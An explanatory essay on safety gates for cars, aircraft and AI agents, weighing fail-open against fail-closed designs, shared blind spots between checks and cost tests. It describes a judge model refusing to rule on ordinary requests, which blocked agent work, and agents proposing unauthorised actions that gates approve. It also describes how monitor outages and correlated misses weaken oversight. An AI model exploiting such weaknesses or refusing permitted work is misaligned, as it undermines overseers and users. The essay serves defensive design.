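On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi couldn't stop in time and hit her too. After it came to a halt, its software had to either keep it still or pull it over to clear the road.

A Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and then pulled over with her underneath. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes this to the collision detection subsystem, which wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises a technical review by the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the car dragged her for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The car had also misjudged its position and failed to recognise that it was already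 in the lane next to the kerb. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact to the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track her.

Pulling over is often the right response to a collision, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. It was wrong here because the software lacked a relevant fact. A fallback action therefore needs reliable information as much as the original action did, and sensors and software are likely to make errors during a crash.

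Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year (an assumed figure), the fleet would have between one such collision every two years and five a year. Ordinary test drives would be unlikely to expose a fault that rare.

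A backup controller that never returns control can also delay or defeat the system's mission after the danger has passed, as Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dynamic Simplex*. Their design switches to the backup quickly, based on the immediate risk, but takes more time to simulate possible futures before it switches back, since the backup is already keeping the system safe. To prevent rapid switching, the design also counts previous switches against returning control, but never against moving to the backup. In a driving simulator with changing weather and failing components, the design led to fewer collisions and better performance than the alternatives they tested.

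An AI agent's usual fallback is to do nothing, which can sometimes cause harm. Suppose an agent takes a shop's website offline for an update, and the gate halts the session after repeated denials. The website then stays offline until someone notices. Waymo's taxis had a similar problem during the San Francisco power cut, when they blocked intersections while waiting for an answer.

### When the checker itself breaks down

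If the service that checks actions goes down, the gate has to allow or block each action without a verdict. Let p be the share of proposed actions that are dangerous, L the loss if one of them runs, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Letting everything through costs pL per action on average, while blocking everything costs (1 − p)B. Failing closed is therefore cheaper only if

L/B > (1 − p)/p

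If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the loss from a dangerous action has to be at least 999 times the cost of a wrong block. If one in twenty is dangerous, 19 times is enough. A single setting for all actions is therefore a poor choice, and designers would do better to choose by the kind of action:

| Kind of action | If the checker is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files or editing a draft with version control | Fail open | The harm is small and a person can undo it |
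| Payments, mass deletions and uploads to outside addresses | Fail closed | The harm may be permanent, and the action can usually wait |
| The second half of a change already under way | Finish or undo it, following a plan approved beforehand | Stopping in the middle may leave the system broken |
| Cancelling a stolen password or stopping a runaway program | Fail open and alert a person | Waiting is the main danger |
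| Steering or braking a moving car | Hand over to a simple backup controller | Neither blocking nor allowing every command is safe |

Blocking also does more harm the longer an outage lasts. Most work can wait two minutes, but a company whose agents handle customer orders may lose a lot in a day. But a gate that fails open gives an attacker a reason to disable the checker.

A checker can fail while still running. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's gate a newer judge, the judge refused to rule on the second-stage requests, and each refusal counted as a block. This was an experiment and harmed nobody, but it shows how a routine model change could stop an agent from doing much of its work. The gate would also seem safer, because its misses fell at the same time.

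A safety layer that fails closed can disrupt many jobs at once if it controls them all. OpenAI's Control Room fails closed, so an outage could leave many research jobs halfway through a change and in need of repair.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

Designers often add a second check to catch what the first one misses. If each check misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, both miss only 2.9 per cent (0.17 × 0.17). Independence here means that a dangerous action that gets past the first check is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

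Suppose instead that 10 per cent of dangerous actions look harmless to every check, perhaps because all the checks use similar models. To miss 17 per cent overall, each check must then miss about 7.8 per cent of the remaining actions. The share that both miss is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.078² ≈ 10.5%

| Number of checks | Misses if errors are independent | Misses with a shared 10% blind spot | False blocks |
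|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 10.5% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 10.0% | 1.2% |

The third check adds almost nothing when there is a shared blind spot, but still adds false blocks. (The last column assumes that each check wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, that these errors are independent, and that any check can block an action.)

The spare computers on Qantas flight 72 protected the aircraft against a broken computer, but not against a flaw they all shared. After the first dive, the aircraft's monitoring system detected a discrepancy in the computer in command and transferred its duties to others. They used the same method on the same false readings, and another computer pushed the nose down again two minutes and 41 seconds after the first dive.

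An agent and its gate can also misunderstand a request in the same way. The agent then proposes an action the user didn't authorise, and the gate approves it. This may explain some of the misses in which Anthropic's classifier wrongly concluded that the user had agreed, although Anthropic's figures don't show how often the agent had made the same mistake.

A judge from a different model family should help, but developers train many models on similar data, so some shared errors will probably remain. A check that uses different evidence seems more likely to fail independently. For instance, one check could read the user's request while another runs the command on a copy of the files and reports what changed. To test whether two checks fail independently, developers can count how many of the first check's misses the second one catches. The second check's overall miss rate doesn't show whether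 the two miss the same cases.

### Does the gate prevent more harm than it causes?

A gate is worth having if the harm it averts exceeds the cost of its mistakes. Let β be its miss rate, α its false-block rate and G the average harm per action that the gate causes in other ways, such as bad fallbacks and half-finished jobs. The test is

p(1 − β)L > (1 − p)αB + G

The left side is the chance that an action is dangerous and the gate stops it, multiplied by the loss the action would have caused. The first term on the right is the loss from blocking safe actions.

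Take Anthropic's March error rates, with β at 17 per cent and α at 0.4 per cent, and suppose that 0.1 per cent of actions are dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the gate stops 8.3 dangerous ones and wrongly blocks about 40 harmless ones. Leaving G aside, it passes the test if a dangerous action costs more than 40/8.3, or about 4.8, times as much as a wrong block. The threshold changes greatly with the other figures:

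| Share of actions that are dangerous | Miss rate | False-block rate | A dangerous action must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 17% | 0.4% | 48 wrong blocks |
| 0.1% | 17% | 0.4% | 4.8 wrong blocks |
| 1% | 17% | 0.4% | 0.5 wrong blocks |
| 0.1% | 54% | 37% | 800 wrong blocks |

The last row uses Claude Code's error rates on AmPermBench, where the requests left many limits unstated. Far more than 0.1 per cent of the actions there were dangerous, so the row isn't a forecast for ordinary work. But it shows that a gate with many false blocks may not be worthwhile when dangerous actions are rare.

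A coding agent's gate passes the test easily because wrongly blocking an action costs little. If a wrong block leads to one retry and wastes $2 of time, the gate passes as long as a dangerous action would cost at least about $10. Deleting somebody's work usually costs far more than that.

G can still change whether the gate is worth having. In the earlier folder example, a dangerous deletion cost $1,000 and a wrong block cost $20. If 0.1 per cent of actions are dangerous, the gate saves about $7,500 per 10,000 actions before subtracting G. If the gate can also ruin a half-finished job at a cost of $100,000, it is worth having only if this happens less than once in about 133,000 actions. Nobody seems to have measured this rate for a deployed agent gate.

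On a motorway, a wrong block can itself cause a crash. Suppose a needless sudden stop does, on average, a tenth as much harm as the collisions the gate is meant to prevent. A dangerous action is then 10 times as harmful as a wrong block, which is enough for the gate to pass the test if one action in a thousand is dangerous. But a car's controller sends many commands every second, and almost all of them are safe. If one in a million is dangerous, a gate with a 0.4 per cent false-block rate passes only if a dangerous action is about 4,800 times as harmful as a wrong block. If a dangerous action is only 10 times as harmful, the gate must block fewer than one in about 120,000 safe commands to pass.

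This is why an error rate that is acceptable for a coding agent would be disastrous in a car, and why the F-16's Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to intervene.

### How engineers reduce these failures

Most remedies aim to make the gate's mistakes rarer, smaller or easier to correct. Boeing, for example, changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree too much, pushes the nose down only once per event, and can't push harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls.

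Redundant sensors reduce the risk that one fault will cause the gate to make a wrong decision. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which reading is wrong, so the revised MCAS in effect fails open. A third sensor can help identify the wrong reading, but the method of combining the readings can itself be flawed, as it was on Qantas flight 72. Airbus redesigned that method after the accident. An agent's gate can get similar protection by checking an important fact in two places, such as confirming a job's owner in both the cluster's records and the user's request.

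Limiting the gate's authority reduces the damage it does when it is wrong. Before the Lion Air crash, Boeing had limited the size of each push by MCAS but not the number of pushes, so a small error could build up into a fatal one. The Airbus protections had better limits near the ground. Below 500 feet, one acted only if the measured angle had stayed high for two seconds, and by then the computers would have rejected a sensor that had been wrong for more than one second. The other didn't operate at landing speeds. The ATSB reports simulations just above 500 feet in which the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of height after a false alarm, even when the pilots did nothing. These limits are probably one reason a similar fault would not have destroyed an aircraft about to land. For AI agents, the equivalent is a gate that can refuse or delay actions but can't delete files or end programs by itself.

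A person who can override the gate can correct its mistakes. Tesla drivers typically pressed the accelerator when their cars slowed for no reason, and the investigation identified no collisions. The slowdowns were also fairly mild, so the override may not be the only reason. An override is useful only if people understand what is happening. The Lion Air pilots had switches that could have cut power to the motor MCAS was using, but Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the flight manual. An override also weakens the gate when the gate is right. Codex limits this problem by sending the overridden action back to its reviewer.

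A silent trial run, like the dry run Google recommends for its policy engine, is a good way to find frequent false blocks before they disrupt anyone. Records from such a run would probably have helped Hyundai, which began looking into complaints in January 2025, first reproduced the early braking in its own fleet in June, and then collected data from customers' cars.

Silent runs are much weaker evidence about rare faults. If a gate makes no false blocks in n independent trials, its true false-block rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that a car's gate wrongly blocks fewer than one command in 120,000 would therefore take about 360,000 harmless commands without a false block. A car that sends ten commands a second would reach that number in ten hours, but most of the commands would be almost identical and so not independent, and the trial would need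 far more varied driving. A silent run also cannot show how an agent reacts to a block.

Fault injection means causing failures on purpose to see what the system does. It can test rare faults without waiting for them to occur naturally, but someone has to think of them first. The reviews, safety analyses and simulations Airbus used when developing the A330 didn't identify the flaw that affected flight 72. The ATSB found that these processes hadn't fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. After the accident, Airbus fed two spikes 1.2 seconds apart into a simulation and reproduced the elevator movements of the first dive.

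Developers of agent gates could run equivalent tests in a disposable environment. They could switch off the checker halfway through a job, give it the wrong owner for a file, make it refuse every request, or delay its answer until the files have changed. They should record the state of the files and services afterwards, because a gate can return the correct error message and still leave a website unable to reach its database.
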